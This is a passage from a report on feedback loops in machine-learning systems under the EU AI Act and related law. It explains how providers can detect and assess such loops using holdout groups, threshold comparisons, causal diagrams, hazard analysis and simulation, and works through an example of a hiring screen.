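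### How wide the duty should be

The best argument for limiting the duty to reused outputs is that people can check compliance. Reuse leaves evidence that a provider can show an authority. Influence depends on what would have happened with different outputs, which no record contains. A large provider that breaches its obligations can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, so it has good reason to want to check its compliance in advance.

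A second argument is that almost every useful system influences its surroundings, as the Act's definition of an AI system reflects. A hospital warning is useful only if staff act on it, and their actions change the later records. A duty to remove all influence would therefore make the warning useless.

Article 15(4) doesn't go that far, because it concerns "possibly biased outputs" and requires providers to reduce the risk only "as far as possible". But since nobody can rule out bias completely, the word "possibly" could still extend the duty to nearly every system that learns from its own use. Small providers might then spend their time documenting trivial effects.

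The duty should keep the wide test but cover only effects that are material and foreseeable. An effect is material if it is large enough to change how the system later treats people. In the hiring example, replacing the recruiters' choices with the model's would cut Black and Hispanic applicants' share of new interview records by more than half, which is clearly material. A tool that only suggested the order for interviewing ten people, all of whom were interviewed, would probably change the records very little.

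Small effects can accumulate, so the limit should apply to the total effect expected over the period in which the provider plans to keep retraining, not to a single round.

An effect is foreseeable if published research, the provider's own tests or reports from customers would lead a competent developer to expect it. Article 9 already uses a similar limit for risks in general. Selective observation is clearly foreseeable for a résumé tool or a credit model. The effect of another vendor's update often would not be foreseeable, at least until monitoring revealed it.

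Even with these limits, influence would be harder to prove than reuse. A provider and an authority could still disagree about the size of an effect, and some harmful loops would stay outside the duty because nobody had expected them. But the narrow duty has a worse fault, because it leaves out lending, hospital warnings and patrol allocation, where a loop can affect who gets credit, who gets treatment and where police go. A wide duty with these limits would at least require someone to ask about loops in those areas.

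### A questionnaire that narrows the duty again

Even if the law uses the wide wording, the people who apply it may still look mainly for reused outputs. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, November 2026) presents a compliance questionnaire for recruitment tools, which researchers in Pisa developed with software and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The questionnaire divides the Act's requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions.

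The item on feedback loops reproduces the duty almost word for word, including the phrase about outputs "influencing inputs". Eight questions follow. One asks the provider to describe the learning procedure "where outputs are used as inputs in future operations", close to the wording the EU dropped. Another asks how the provider prevents low-quality outputs from feeding future learning.

A provider of a hiring tool could answer both questions truthfully and still miss the tool's feedback loop. It might report that it trains the tool only on interview results, never on the tool's own scores. None of the eight questions directly covers applicants who have no interview results because the tool ranked them too low.

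One broader question is about which inputs the system uses for learning after deployment, such as machine outputs, human feedback, monitoring and decisions. The next is about how the provider assesses the effect of these inputs on data quality and fairness. A careful team could use these two questions to find the hiring loop, but only if it already understood that the tool's scores determine whose results come back.

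Another question in the questionnaire is whether recruiters' evaluations feed into updates when they differ from the tool's output. If a company updated the tool with only those evaluations, the tool's output would help determine which cases entered the training data. This would meet the influence test even though the evaluations come from people.

The questions on feedback loops also begin by asking whether the system learns after deployment. The tool that Punzi and colleagues have in mind uses another company's language model without further training, so its provider might answer no and stop there. The questionnaire is unofficial and is presented as a way to gather evidence and prompt reflection. Adding a question about which applicants have no recorded outcome, and whether the tool contributed to that, would close much of the gap.

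### Rules outside the AI Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) does more to address feedback loops on large online platforms than the AI Act does. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. Under Article 34, the providers of these services must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider recommender systems, and it covers effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and mental well-being, among other things.

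These duties apply whether or not outputs are biased or a system continues to learn. If X's feed leads people to follow political activists and then learns from what they read, X must assess the effect on public debate. Article 35 requires the platform to mitigate the risks it finds, which can include changing its algorithms. The duties do not apply to Netflix, because it distributes its own catalogue rather than publishing material on its users' behalf. Smaller platforms are also exempt, even if their feedback loops are strong.

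The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many organisations that use AI on people. Article 35 requires them to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. Such processing includes extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. The organisation must review the assessment at least when the risk changes.

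The AI Act usually does not require a private employer to assess how a résumé tool affects fundamental rights, but the GDPR may well require a data protection assessment. The employer decides how to use the applicants' data and knows whom it interviewed. However, the GDPR does not specifically require the assessment to cover feedback loops, so the employer could complete it without considering how today's rejections affect next year's model.

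Police forces have similar duties under the Law Enforcement Directive, but FRA doubts that these apply to place-based forecasts, which usually rely on aggregated statistics instead of personal data. The directive's limits on automated decisions probably don't apply either, because a person normally decides where patrols go.

Anti-discrimination law can still apply. FRA explains that a seemingly neutral forecast may be indirect discrimination if it leads police to target an ethnic group more than others, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is proportionate. But someone would have to detect the pattern and bring a case. The law does not require the police to test the software for a loop first.

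The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. A rise in false alarms matters under these rules even if it affects every group equally. Hospitals that build models for their own use have lighter obligations, although their models can have the same feedback loops. EU guidance uses examples and a flowchart to help manufacturers distinguish significant software changes from minor ones. Schnurr suggests drawing on this guidance for the AI Act's guidelines, although it was written for devices certified under older rules.

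The United States has a comparable mechanism for planned updates to medical devices. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. According to FDA guidance, a plan for an AI device should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their risks. After approval, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan for a hospital model could require checking whether earlier warnings had changed patients' outcomes, but how useful that check is would depend on what the hospital had recorded about their treatment.

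China regulates recommenders more directly. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require providers to regularly review their algorithms, models, data and results, and prohibit models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The rules cover harms that Article 15(4) leaves out, but reviewing results does not necessarily reveal a loop. In the Chinese sleep campaign, the platform could attribute the rise in late-night use to the boosted clips only because it had kept a comparison group without the boost.

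## How to detect a loop in a running system

Without a comparison group like the Chinese video platform's, an operator usually has to rely on drift monitors, which compare recent data with older data and raise an alert when the two differ. An alert shows that the data changed, but not whether the system caused the change.

Suppose a bank's monitor finds that applicants' average credit score has fallen by 15 points in a year. The cause could be a recession, a software fault that records missing scores as zero, or the bank's own refusals, if good borrowers heard about them and went elsewhere. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that a change in the population and a fault in the data pipeline can produce the same shift. They reproduce both on older data with known outcomes to estimate how much each one harms the model.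 A feedback loop is harder to isolate because it can look exactly like an outside change in the population.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) proposes a diagram of which variables affect which. When a monitor detects a shift, the method divides it among the variables using Shapley values, a game theory technique for sharing a total among its contributors. It might trace a change in a promotion-ranking model to an outreach program whose new policy brought in different customers. The diagram can reveal a feedback loop only if someone has drawn an arrow from the model's outputs to its later inputs.

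Monitors also raise alerts about changes that don't matter. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every drift test gave a highly significant result, but none of the results mattered in practice. Alerts without a clear cause can lead staff to ignore later ones, according to the review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026).

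A loop that has settled causes no further drift, so a drift monitor installed after that point cannot detect it. Drift detectors can also miss an active loop. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested two common detectors on simulated loops. DDM, which detects rising error, missed the loop in every scenario, because a loop does not necessarily raise the error and may lower it. ADWIN, used here to detect changes in the inputs, found all but the weakest loops when the model was causing drift, but it would have reacted the same way to drift from any other cause.

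### What to record

To tell these causes apart, an organisation must be able to trace each case from output to outcome and into the training data.

| Record | Why it matters | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Output, even if nobody used it | Shows what the system would have recommended | Provider or deployer |
| Model version | Links a late outcome to the model that affected it | Provider |
| Decision taken | Shows whether anyone followed the output | Deployer |
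| Who saw the output, and when | Separates people it could have influenced from the rest | Deployer |
| Later outcome | Shows what happened after the decision | Deployer |
| Origin of each training record | Shows whether the system selected, altered or wrote it | Whoever trains the model |

If chance played a part in a decision, the log should also include the probability of each option. Inverse-probability weighting is impossible without it.

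Outcomes can become known long after a system produces its output. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* gives delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. A lender that retrains its model monthly could therefore retrain it 36 times before learning how a loan turned out.

Even complete logs can't show whether a borrower who defaulted at a high interest rate would also have defaulted at a lower one. Finding out requires comparing that borrower with similar borrowers whom the score did not affect.

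### Holdout groups

A holdout group consists of randomly chosen cases on which nobody acts on the system's output. A hospital with a readmission model could set one up like this:

1. Choose the outcome in advance, such as readmission within 30 days, and the number of patients needed.
2. Assign each patient at random, for example 5% to the holdout and 95% to the normal process.
3. Score everyone, but hide the scores of holdout patients from staff, who give those patients the care they would have given without the model.
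4. Record outcomes in the same way for both groups.
5. Compare everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, including patients whose doctors ignored the score.
6. Train one model on the holdout records and another on an equal number of records from the normal process. Then compare their scores for the same new patients.

The fifth step measures whether the system changes outcomes, and the sixth measures whether that change affects the next model. Suppose 12% of holdout patients return to hospital, compared with 10% of the others. A model trained on the others will predict about 10% on average, which is too low for patients who get no extra care.

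The organisation also has to decide how to handle holdout cases without the system. An employer could let recruiters choose among the holdout applicants without seeing any scores. This would show how the tool changes the records compared with recruiters working alone, but the employer would still have no results for applicants whom both the tool and the recruiters would reject. To get those results, it would have to interview some applicants at random.

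The number of cases needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. For two groups of equal size, the standard approximation is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *n* is the number of cases in each group and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two outcome rates. The figure 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference. The figure 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the given size, at 80%. For rates of 10% and 12%,

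*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,800.

The hospital would need about 14,700 patients in each group to tell 10% from 11%. With only 500 in each, it would miss a difference between 10% and 12% about five times in six. Finding "no significant difference" in a small holdout is therefore weak evidence that no loop exists.

A small holdout affects fewer patients but takes longer. With 5% of patients in the holdout, the hospital needs about 2,200 patients in it and 41,000 outside it. At 4,000 discharges a month, that takes about 11 months, compared with two months for an equal split.

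### Spillover between the groups

A holdout measures a system's effect accurately only if the system does not indirectly affect the holdout cases. Doctors who see scores for 95% of their patients may learn which kinds of patient the model flags and start giving similar holdout patients extra care. The further this spillover extends, the more it can hide the loop. If the readmission rate is 10% among scored patients and spillover lowers the holdout's rate from 12% to 11%, the hospital will measure only half the real effect. If spillover lowers the holdout's rate to 10%, the hospital will find no difference, even though the model has changed care in both groups.

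If the hospital retrains the model on records from both groups and uses the new version for everyone, each group's data can also affect the other's later scores. The policing trial in Los Angeles had this problem.

Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If patrols drive burglars into the unpatrolled holdout streets, burglaries fall in one group and rise in the other, and the difference between the groups is larger than the number of burglaries prevented.

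The usual remedy is to randomise whole wards, hospitals or cities. This requires more patients, because those in the same ward resemble each other and each additional one adds less information. The required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how similar they are. With 50 patients per ward and ρ = 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so a trial that needed 3,800 patients per group would need about 7,600 per group, or roughly 150 wards. To study a loop that runs through retraining, the hospital would also have to train a separate model for each group.

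However users of a social platform are randomly divided into groups, friends in different groups still influence each other. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes experiments on platforms that let outsiders modify the feed or the app. Participants stay in their existing networks, so researchers can study this spillover, for instance by comparing people who have many friends in the experiment with people who have few.

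### Comparisons without an experiment

A decision threshold can provide a comparison without random assignment. Suppose the hospital offers a follow-up visit to every patient whose predicted risk is at least 30%. Patients with predicted risks of 29% and 31% are almost alike, but only those at 31% get a visit. If 29% of patients just below the threshold return to hospital and only 24% of those just above it do, the visits probably kept about 5 patients in every 100 from returning.

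This comparison assumes that without the visits, the readmission rate would have changed smoothly across the threshold. The assumption fails if another programme uses the same threshold, or if staff adjust patients' details to move them above it. An unusually large number of patients just above 30% would suggest that staff are doing this. The result also applies only to patients near the threshold, and the loop may be stronger or weaker for others.

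A lender can't use the method to fill in missing repayment data, because applicants just below the cut-off never got a loan. It could still compare an outcome that exists for applicants on both sides of the cut-off, such as their credit scores two years later.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses a threshold study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. An ad's score determines its place on the page, so researchers can compare ads that narrowly won a place with ads that narrowly lost it. Showing an ad in first place instead of second raised clicks per display by 0.0048, a 21% increase over the second-place average of about 0.023.

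A staggered roll-out allows another comparison. Suppose one hospital starts using a model in January and a second in July. Between the six months before January and the six months after, the readmission rate falls from 14% to 11% at the first hospital and from 13% to 12% at the second. The first hospital's rate falls by 3 percentage points, but the second's falls by 1 point without the model, so the model's estimated effect is a 2-point fall.

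This comparison assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the model. That is doubtful if managers introduced the model first at the hospital with the worst problems and that hospital was also hiring more nurses. The assumption is more plausible if the rates followed similar trends in earlier years, and even more so if the order of roll-out was random. The comparison also assumes that the hospitals do not affect each other.

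After July, both hospitals have the model, so this comparison can't detect a loop that takes two years to form. Using the first hospital as a stable baseline for the second would be a mistake, because the model's effect at the first may still be growing.

### Measuring influence directly

Hardt and colleagues propose a measure called performative power, the extent to which a firm can change people's behaviour or data by changing its algorithm. For *N* people it is

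*P* = sup over *f* of (1/*N*) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_f(*u*))],

where *z*(*u*) is person *u*'s data under the current system and *z*_f(*u*) is what the data would be if the firm took action *f*. "Dist" is a chosen measure of distance, such as the difference in hours watched, and "sup" means the largest value that any available action could produce.

An investigator can get a lower bound on *P* by measuring the effect of one change well, because *P* is at least as large as the effect of any single action. This doesn't require trying every action or knowing how the algorithm works. A high value means the firm could change people's behaviour a great deal, which is a reason to look for a loop, but it does not establish that a loop exists or that anyone has suffered harm.

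In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this influence for search engines without the companies' help. They built a browser extension that rearranged search results on the user's computer. For each Google search, the extension randomly chose the original page or one of six altered versions, such as one with the first two results swapped or one with advertisements hidden. It hid the page until the change was complete, which took about 40 milliseconds, and showed the same version if the user reloaded the page or repeated the search.

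The experiment ran for five months with 85 participants. It recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after the researchers removed those from each person's first four days and those on pages the extension could not read reliably. Almost 99% of the clicks were on Google.

| Change to Google's results | Clicks on the result that was originally first |
|---|---|
| None | 43% of searches |
| Moved down one place | 24% |
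| Moved down two places | About 16% |

The first result kept 56% of its clicks when it was moved to second place, close to the 57% that Chaney and colleagues assumed in their simulations of recommenders. On the 3.2% of searches where Google showed a shopping box, moving the result down one place and adding advertisements and boxes above it reduced its clicks by 66%.

In each of the reordered versions, whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. Raw clicks could therefore support several different rankings in a search engine that learned from them. But Google's original first result got more clicks at the top than other results did when placed there, so Google's order was not arbitrary.

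The experiment assumes that rearranging a page does not affect a person's behaviour in later searches. If participants had noticed poor results and stopped trusting the top of the page, their behaviour on unaltered pages would have changed too. The researchers therefore kept the changes small. An earlier experiment on Bing, in the European Commission's case against Google, had ended after one week because of the loss of quality. The participants were also people the researchers had contacted personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for all users.

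More recent studies have extended the method to social media. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to alter feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, assigning two-sevenths of users to a control group and one-seventh to each of five alternatives. Posts for the control group went through the same server but kept their order, so any delay affected everyone. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Such losses can distort the comparison if one version of the feed drives away more people than another, or different kinds of people.

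*Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that places experimental posts in the Reddit interface on a participant's own computer. Votes and comments on those posts never reach Reddit. This protects other users from the experiment, but it also prevents Reddit's algorithm from learning from the participants' reactions, so the return path of the loop is missing.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested directly whether a system's decisions affect the data it later receives, using a method they call the checkerboard. Suppose a lender approves applicants with low incomes and refuses those with high incomes for 1,000 applications, then does the reverse for the next 1,000, and keeps alternating. If approvals attract similar applicants, the share of low-income applicants will rise in the first period and fall in the second. An outside cause such as a recession is unlikely to follow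 the same schedule, so this pattern suggests that the lender's decisions are changing who applies.

In simulations without a loop, the method raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, although the researchers had set the test's significance level at 1%. It found nearly all the loops they had added to loan and drinking-water data, except the weakest. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.172% of cases were fraud. It can also mistake a gradual outside change for a loop if cases move from one side of the pattern to the other within a period. Nobody had tried the method on a real system. A lender that used it would have to make some decisions it knew were wrong.

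### Errors that shrink for the wrong reason

Falling errors are a warning sign if the outcomes depend on the predictions. *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) uses a well-known dataset from Boston to simulate a website that estimates house prices. In the simulation, buyers and sellers see the same estimate and take it to be the market price.

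For each new sale, the parties follow the estimate with probability *p*. If they do, the simulation draws the price (on a logarithmic scale) from a bell curve centred on the estimate, with a variance of *s* times the model's current mean squared error. If they don't, the house sells for its original price. Each sale replaces the oldest one in the data, and the program retrains the model at regular intervals, such as every 20 sales. Khritankov calls *p* usage and *s* adherence, although a smaller *s* means that people follow the estimate more closely.

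Suppose everyone follows the estimate, *s* is 0.3 and the model's mean squared error is 100. Once sales that followed the estimate have replaced all the old data, the error falls to about 30. It falls to about 9 after a second full replacement and 2.7 after a third. The model has learned nothing new about houses, and its error would still be about 100 if one could measure it against the prices buyers would have paid without the estimates.

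Testing a model on data kept out of its training, the usual guard against misleading accuracy, does not help here because the people in that data followed the estimates too. In the simulation, R², the share of the variation in prices that the model explains, approached 1 on such data. With *p* at 0.75, this happened for a linear model whenever *s* was below 1.25, and for a more flexible model based on decision trees when *s* was below 0.5. When fewer than half the users followed the estimates, R² sometimes stayed below 1 or fell.

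Khritankov derives four checks from this:

- Find out whether the data come from people who rely on the predictions, or from surroundings that those people affect.
- Estimate how many users follow the predictions and how closely. A loop is possible if *p* may exceed 0.5 while *s* is below 1.
- In a test or simulation, start from pairs of different data sets and run each through the system. If the gap between their accuracy scores shrinks by at least a constant factor, there is a loop.
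- In the running system, keep a simple baseline model and watch whether its accuracy improves over time.

The third check rested on a conjecture, which *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* later supported with proofs for cases where the errors shrink towards zero. The paper also provides a simpler check, tracking the residuals (the differences between outcomes and predictions). In its simulations, the residuals gathered around zero when everyone followed the predictions exactly. The residuals hardly changed when only 10% of users followed the predictions, and spread ever wider when everyone followed them very loosely (*s* = 3). A property website could plot the share of sales within 1% of its estimate each month. If the share kept rising although nobody had improved the model, that would be a reason to investigate.

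These checks can raise false alarms. Khritankov justifies the baseline check with the No Free Lunch theorem, but that theorem concerns averages over all possible problems, and a particular market can become easier to predict. If builders put up hundreds of nearly identical flats, even a simple model will get more accurate. Better record-keeping could have the same effect.

The checks can also miss loops. A hospital warning that prevents the predicted outcome tends to raise the model's apparent error, and a hiring tool's accuracy may stay steady while its records omit everyone it rejected. The limits of 0.5 and 1 come from one simulated housing market, so a system outside them isn't necessarily safe. The later simulations used only linear models and assumed that users' reliance on the predictions never changed.

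A log of who saw the estimate would help the website distinguish a loop from a market that has become easier to predict. If errors shrink only for sales where the parties saw the estimate, the estimates are probably affecting prices. If errors shrink equally for other sales, the market may have become easier to predict, or the estimates may have spread through the prices of neighbouring houses. People who look up an estimate may also differ from those who don't, so this check works best if the website hides some estimates at random.

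### When a holdout is unethical or unlawful

A holdout is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether acting on the model's output helps. Once there is good evidence that a hospital's warnings save lives, hiding them from staff would endanger patients, so the hospital should decide in advance what evidence would end the experiment. Ending it removes the comparison group, possibly before the hospital has retrained the model on the patients its warnings helped.

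Smaller experiments can still provide some of the information. The hospital could randomly assign each patient a threshold of 28% or 32%, so that everyone at clearly high risk still gets a visit. If it has 100 places in a support programme and 300 equally suitable patients, it could fill the places by lottery. A police force could hide some forecasts from its patrol officers and still answer every emergency call.

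The law may rule out other designs. Medical experiments often need approval from an ethics committee and the patients' consent. EU consumer credit rules generally allow a loan only if the lender's assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay, so a bank can't lend at random to people it expects to default. But it may be able to approve a random selection of applicants who meet the legal standard and fall just below its own stricter cut-off.

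Even a harmless holdout may not attract volunteers. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) models a market in which each seller would prefer the website to hide its estimates for all other homes, because the loop would then stop inflating the errors. But no seller gains from hiding the estimate for their own home. The website would therefore have to choose which homes to hold out, and it could rotate them to spread the burden among sellers. Rotation makes slow loops harder to detect, because a home that has just joined the holdout may still be affected by earlier estimates.

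### Evidence split between provider and deployer

The provider of a résumé tool and the employer using it have to run the full test together, because the provider has the model and the employer has the outcomes. The provider's software could assign applicants to groups at random, score all of them and hide the holdout group's scores. The employer would record outcomes under the same case numbers. For a basic comparison, the employer would need to send back only how many applicants were in each group and how many were successful, for each model version.

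To find out whether the difference affects the next model, someone has to train on individual records. The employer could run the provider's training code on its own computers and return only the differences between the two models' scores. It would also have to calculate any results by ethnicity or disability itself, because the AI Act lets it use such data to detect bias but not pass the data on. Even totals can identify people if a group has only two or three members.

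Most employers are too small to detect a loop by themselves. A firm with 300 applicants a year would need about 25 years to fill two groups of 3,800. If 100 employers each contributed 38 applicants to each group, the provider could reach that number in one year. However, a strong loop at a few of the employers might not show up in the average. The provider is usually the only party in contact with all the employers, so it would have to organise the test, and the employers would have to agree to it in their contracts.

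## How to assess a loop before release

Before release, a system has no records of live use and no holdout group. Its provider can still diagram how its outputs could reach later inputs, estimate the strength of each link, and simulate several rounds of retraining.

### Causal loop diagrams

A causal loop diagram consists of variables joined by arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means both variables change in the same direction, as when more interviews lead to more hires. A minus sign means they change in opposite directions. Arrows that lead back to the variable where they started form a loop. The loop reinforces a change if it has no minus signs or an even number of them, and dampens the change if the number is odd.

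To find the arrows, the provider asks who responds to the output, including the staff who see it, the institution that keeps the records, and the people it concerns. Suppose a company plans to sell a résumé tool that learns from a database listing every applicant as "hired" or "not hired". Unlike the tool Li and colleagues tested, this tool would count everyone it rejected as a failure. Suppose also that it initially underrates applicants who trained abroad, although they are as good as the others.

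| From | To | Sign | Whose behaviour matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underrating of foreign-trained applicants | Their interviews | − | Recruiters |
| Their interviews | Their recorded hires | + | Interviewers |
| Their recorded hires | Underrating by the next model | − | Provider |
| Underrating of foreign-trained applicants | Average ability of those who still get interviews | + | Recruiters |
| Average ability of those interviewed | Their recorded hires | + | Interviewers |
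| Their interviews | Number who apply next year | + | Applicants |

Underrating leads to fewer interviews, fewer recorded hires and then more underrating. That loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. The table also contains a dampening loop. If only the strongest foreign-trained applicants get interviews, they do well, and their results raise the next model's scores for foreign-trained applicants.

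The last row does not lead back to the scores yet. *Fairness in AI* (2024) warns that constant rejection might discourage people from applying, but this could lower or raise later scores. If the strongest applicants give up first, the group's hire rate falls, and if the weakest do, it rises. A provider that doesn't know which will happen should put a question mark on the arrow from this row to the scores.

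*Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) applies such a diagram to a simplified lending system. Loans create a reinforcing loop, because they help people build credit, which helps them get more loans. Defaults create a dampening loop, because they lower credit scores, and people with low scores get fewer loans on which to default. For some groups, the dampening loop can turn the reinforcing loop from virtuous to vicious, since people who get fewer loans have fewer chances to build credit. A lender that tracked only the number of defaults could mistake this for an improvement.

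A diagram also depends on who draws it. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2024) points out that people who attribute differences between groups to individual behaviour draw different diagrams from people who attribute them to outside causes. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) proposes drawing diagrams together with the affected communities. Applicants, for example, probably know better than engineers whether a few rejections would make them stop applying.

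Providers can also look for loops in a diagram of how data move between processes. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (2025) does this for a system that matches pupils with schools. The loop appears as a cycle in the diagram. Earlier simulations suggested that this loop could lead schools to act strategically and increase inequality among pupils.

### Hazard analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method from safety engineering that looks for failures of control as well as broken parts. It has four steps:

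1. List the losses to avoid, such as qualified people missing out on jobs, and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back to the controller.
3. Look for actions that would be unsafe if someone took them, failed to take them or took them at the wrong time.
4. Work out what could cause those unsafe actions.

In STPA, "feedback" means the information that returns to a controller, so a missing feedback loop can be a hazard. With the résumé tool, retraining on records that count rejected applicants as failures would be an unsafe action. This could happen because nobody at the employer told the provider what "not hired" meant.

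Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a sepsis warning for premature babies, an automatic insulin system and image generators. They noticed that if a hospital requires doctors to use the sepsis warning, the warning effectively controls their decisions, even though its designers meant it as advice. In all three cases, they found that retraining, updates or wider use can outpace the safeguards, a hazard that STPA does not usually consider. They also found that model developers often had no way to report problems to the people who had collected the data.

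One researcher did the three analyses, and colleagues and outside experts checked them, so the study does not show whether another team would find the same hazards. STPA is also labour-intensive and needs experts, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025). A small provider might apply it only to the loops in its diagram that look most dangerous.

### Closed-loop simulation

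Neither kind of diagram shows how large an effect will become. For that, the provider can simulate the system together with the responses to it:

1. Create a population whose true characteristics are known, such as applicants with a set chance of succeeding at interview.
2. Run the model on them and turn its scores into decisions.
3. Apply the assumed responses, and keep only the records that the real system would keep.
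4. Retrain on those records and repeat for many rounds.
5. Run the simulation again with the same applicants, random numbers and retraining schedule, but with outputs that have no effect on anyone.
6. Repeat both versions with other random numbers and other assumptions.

The difference between the two versions is the effect of the loop. In the recommender simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, for example, users follow a recommendation with a set probability. Setting that probability to zero would give the comparison in step 5, because the model would keep learning from users who ignored its recommendations.

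An ordinary test on fixed data can't measure this effect. It compares a model's predictions with existing records, which stay the same whichever model the provider tests. If recruiters once interviewed someone whom the new tool would reject, the test data include that person's interview result, but the records produced by using the tool would not. The test measures the errors in the first round but not how they affect the data for the second.

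*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation tool that helps find which choices most affect long-term fairness. The researchers tried 768 combinations of settings for a lending system. The lending rule alone accounted for about 77% of the variation in long-term unfairness. A rule that maximised the bank's utility produced less long-term unfairness than one that gave good borrowers in both racial groups an equal chance of a loan. This result depends on the measure, because the researchers compared the groups' overall approval rates, which the equal-chance rule does not try to equalise.

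Another simulation modelled a system that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction. The average gap between men's and women's scores grew from 0.25% to 2.86%, and the type of model accounted for 97% of the variation. Assumptions about how patients and doctors would respond made little difference within the ranges tested. A developer could therefore focus on choosing the model, as long as the true responses lie within those ranges.

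### A worked assessment of a hiring screen

The provider of the résumé tool can now estimate the tool's loop gain. The numbers in this example are illustrative. In a trial on past applications, the tool recommends foreign-trained applicants for interview 10% less often than equally good applicants who trained locally. Each retraining will use only the latest round of records.

The strength of each link is the percentage change in the effect for a 1% change in the cause. Multiplying the strengths gives the loop's gain, at least while the gap is small.

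| Link | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower scores reduce interviews | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Fewer interviews reduce recorded hires | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Fewer recorded hires reduce the next scores | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Loop gain | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The first link can exceed 1 because the employer interviews only people near the top of the list, so a small drop in scores can push many below the cut-off. Recruiters could weaken this link by overruling the tool, but the provider shouldn't count on it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) studied 528 people who screened résumés with biased AI recommendations (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). Without AI, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often, but when the AI favoured one group, they followed it up to 90% of the time (TechRepublic, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations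 90% of the Time, Research Says*).

The second link is below 1 if the foreign-trained applicants who still get interviews are unusually good. An employer may already have evidence about this. At the firm that Li and colleagues studied, applicants went at random to strict or lenient screeners, and those the strict screeners chose did no better at interview than those the lenient screeners chose. The dampening loop would probably have been weak there, although a tool that predicts success better than the screeners did could strengthen it. The third link is below 1 because the provider uses regularisation, which makes the model reproduce only part of a difference in the data.

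The projected gap in interview rates then depends on the gain:

| Retrainings | Outputs have no effect | Gain 0.6 | Gain 0.9 | Gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 6.0% | 9.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 0% | 3.6% | 8.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 0% | 1.3% | 6.6% | 20.7% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 29.9% |

If the outputs had no effect, the first retraining would remove the gap, because the new records would show that both groups do equally well. With a gain below 1, the gap still closes, but foreign-trained applicants lose interviews in the meantime. With a gain of 1.2, the gap passes 20% at the fourth retraining. That would break the four-fifths rule, under which American regulators flag a group selected at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group.

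If the provider's range were 0.6 to 0.9, it could reasonably release the tool with regular retraining and monitoring, provided the initial gap was acceptable. With a range of 0.6 to 1.2, it can't tell whether the gap will disappear or triple, and the midpoint of 0.9 doesn't show that the loop is safe. The provider should release only a version that isn't retrained, or find out more before it allows retraining. If the whole range were above 1, it should redesign the tool.

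The next step is to measure the first link more precisely, because with the other links at their highest estimates, the gain exceeds 1 only if the first link is stronger than 1.25. A short trial could narrow the estimate for that link by having recruiters use the tool on past applications, with its scores for some applicants changed at random. If the trial put the link's strength between 1.0 and 1.2, the highest possible gain would be 0.96 and the verdict would change.

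The provider could also stop counting rejected applicants as failures, so that fewer interviews would no longer lower the group's recorded success rate. But the provider would still see outcomes only for applicants who were interviewed, so the employer might still have to interview some of the rejected applicants at random.

### How serious a loop is

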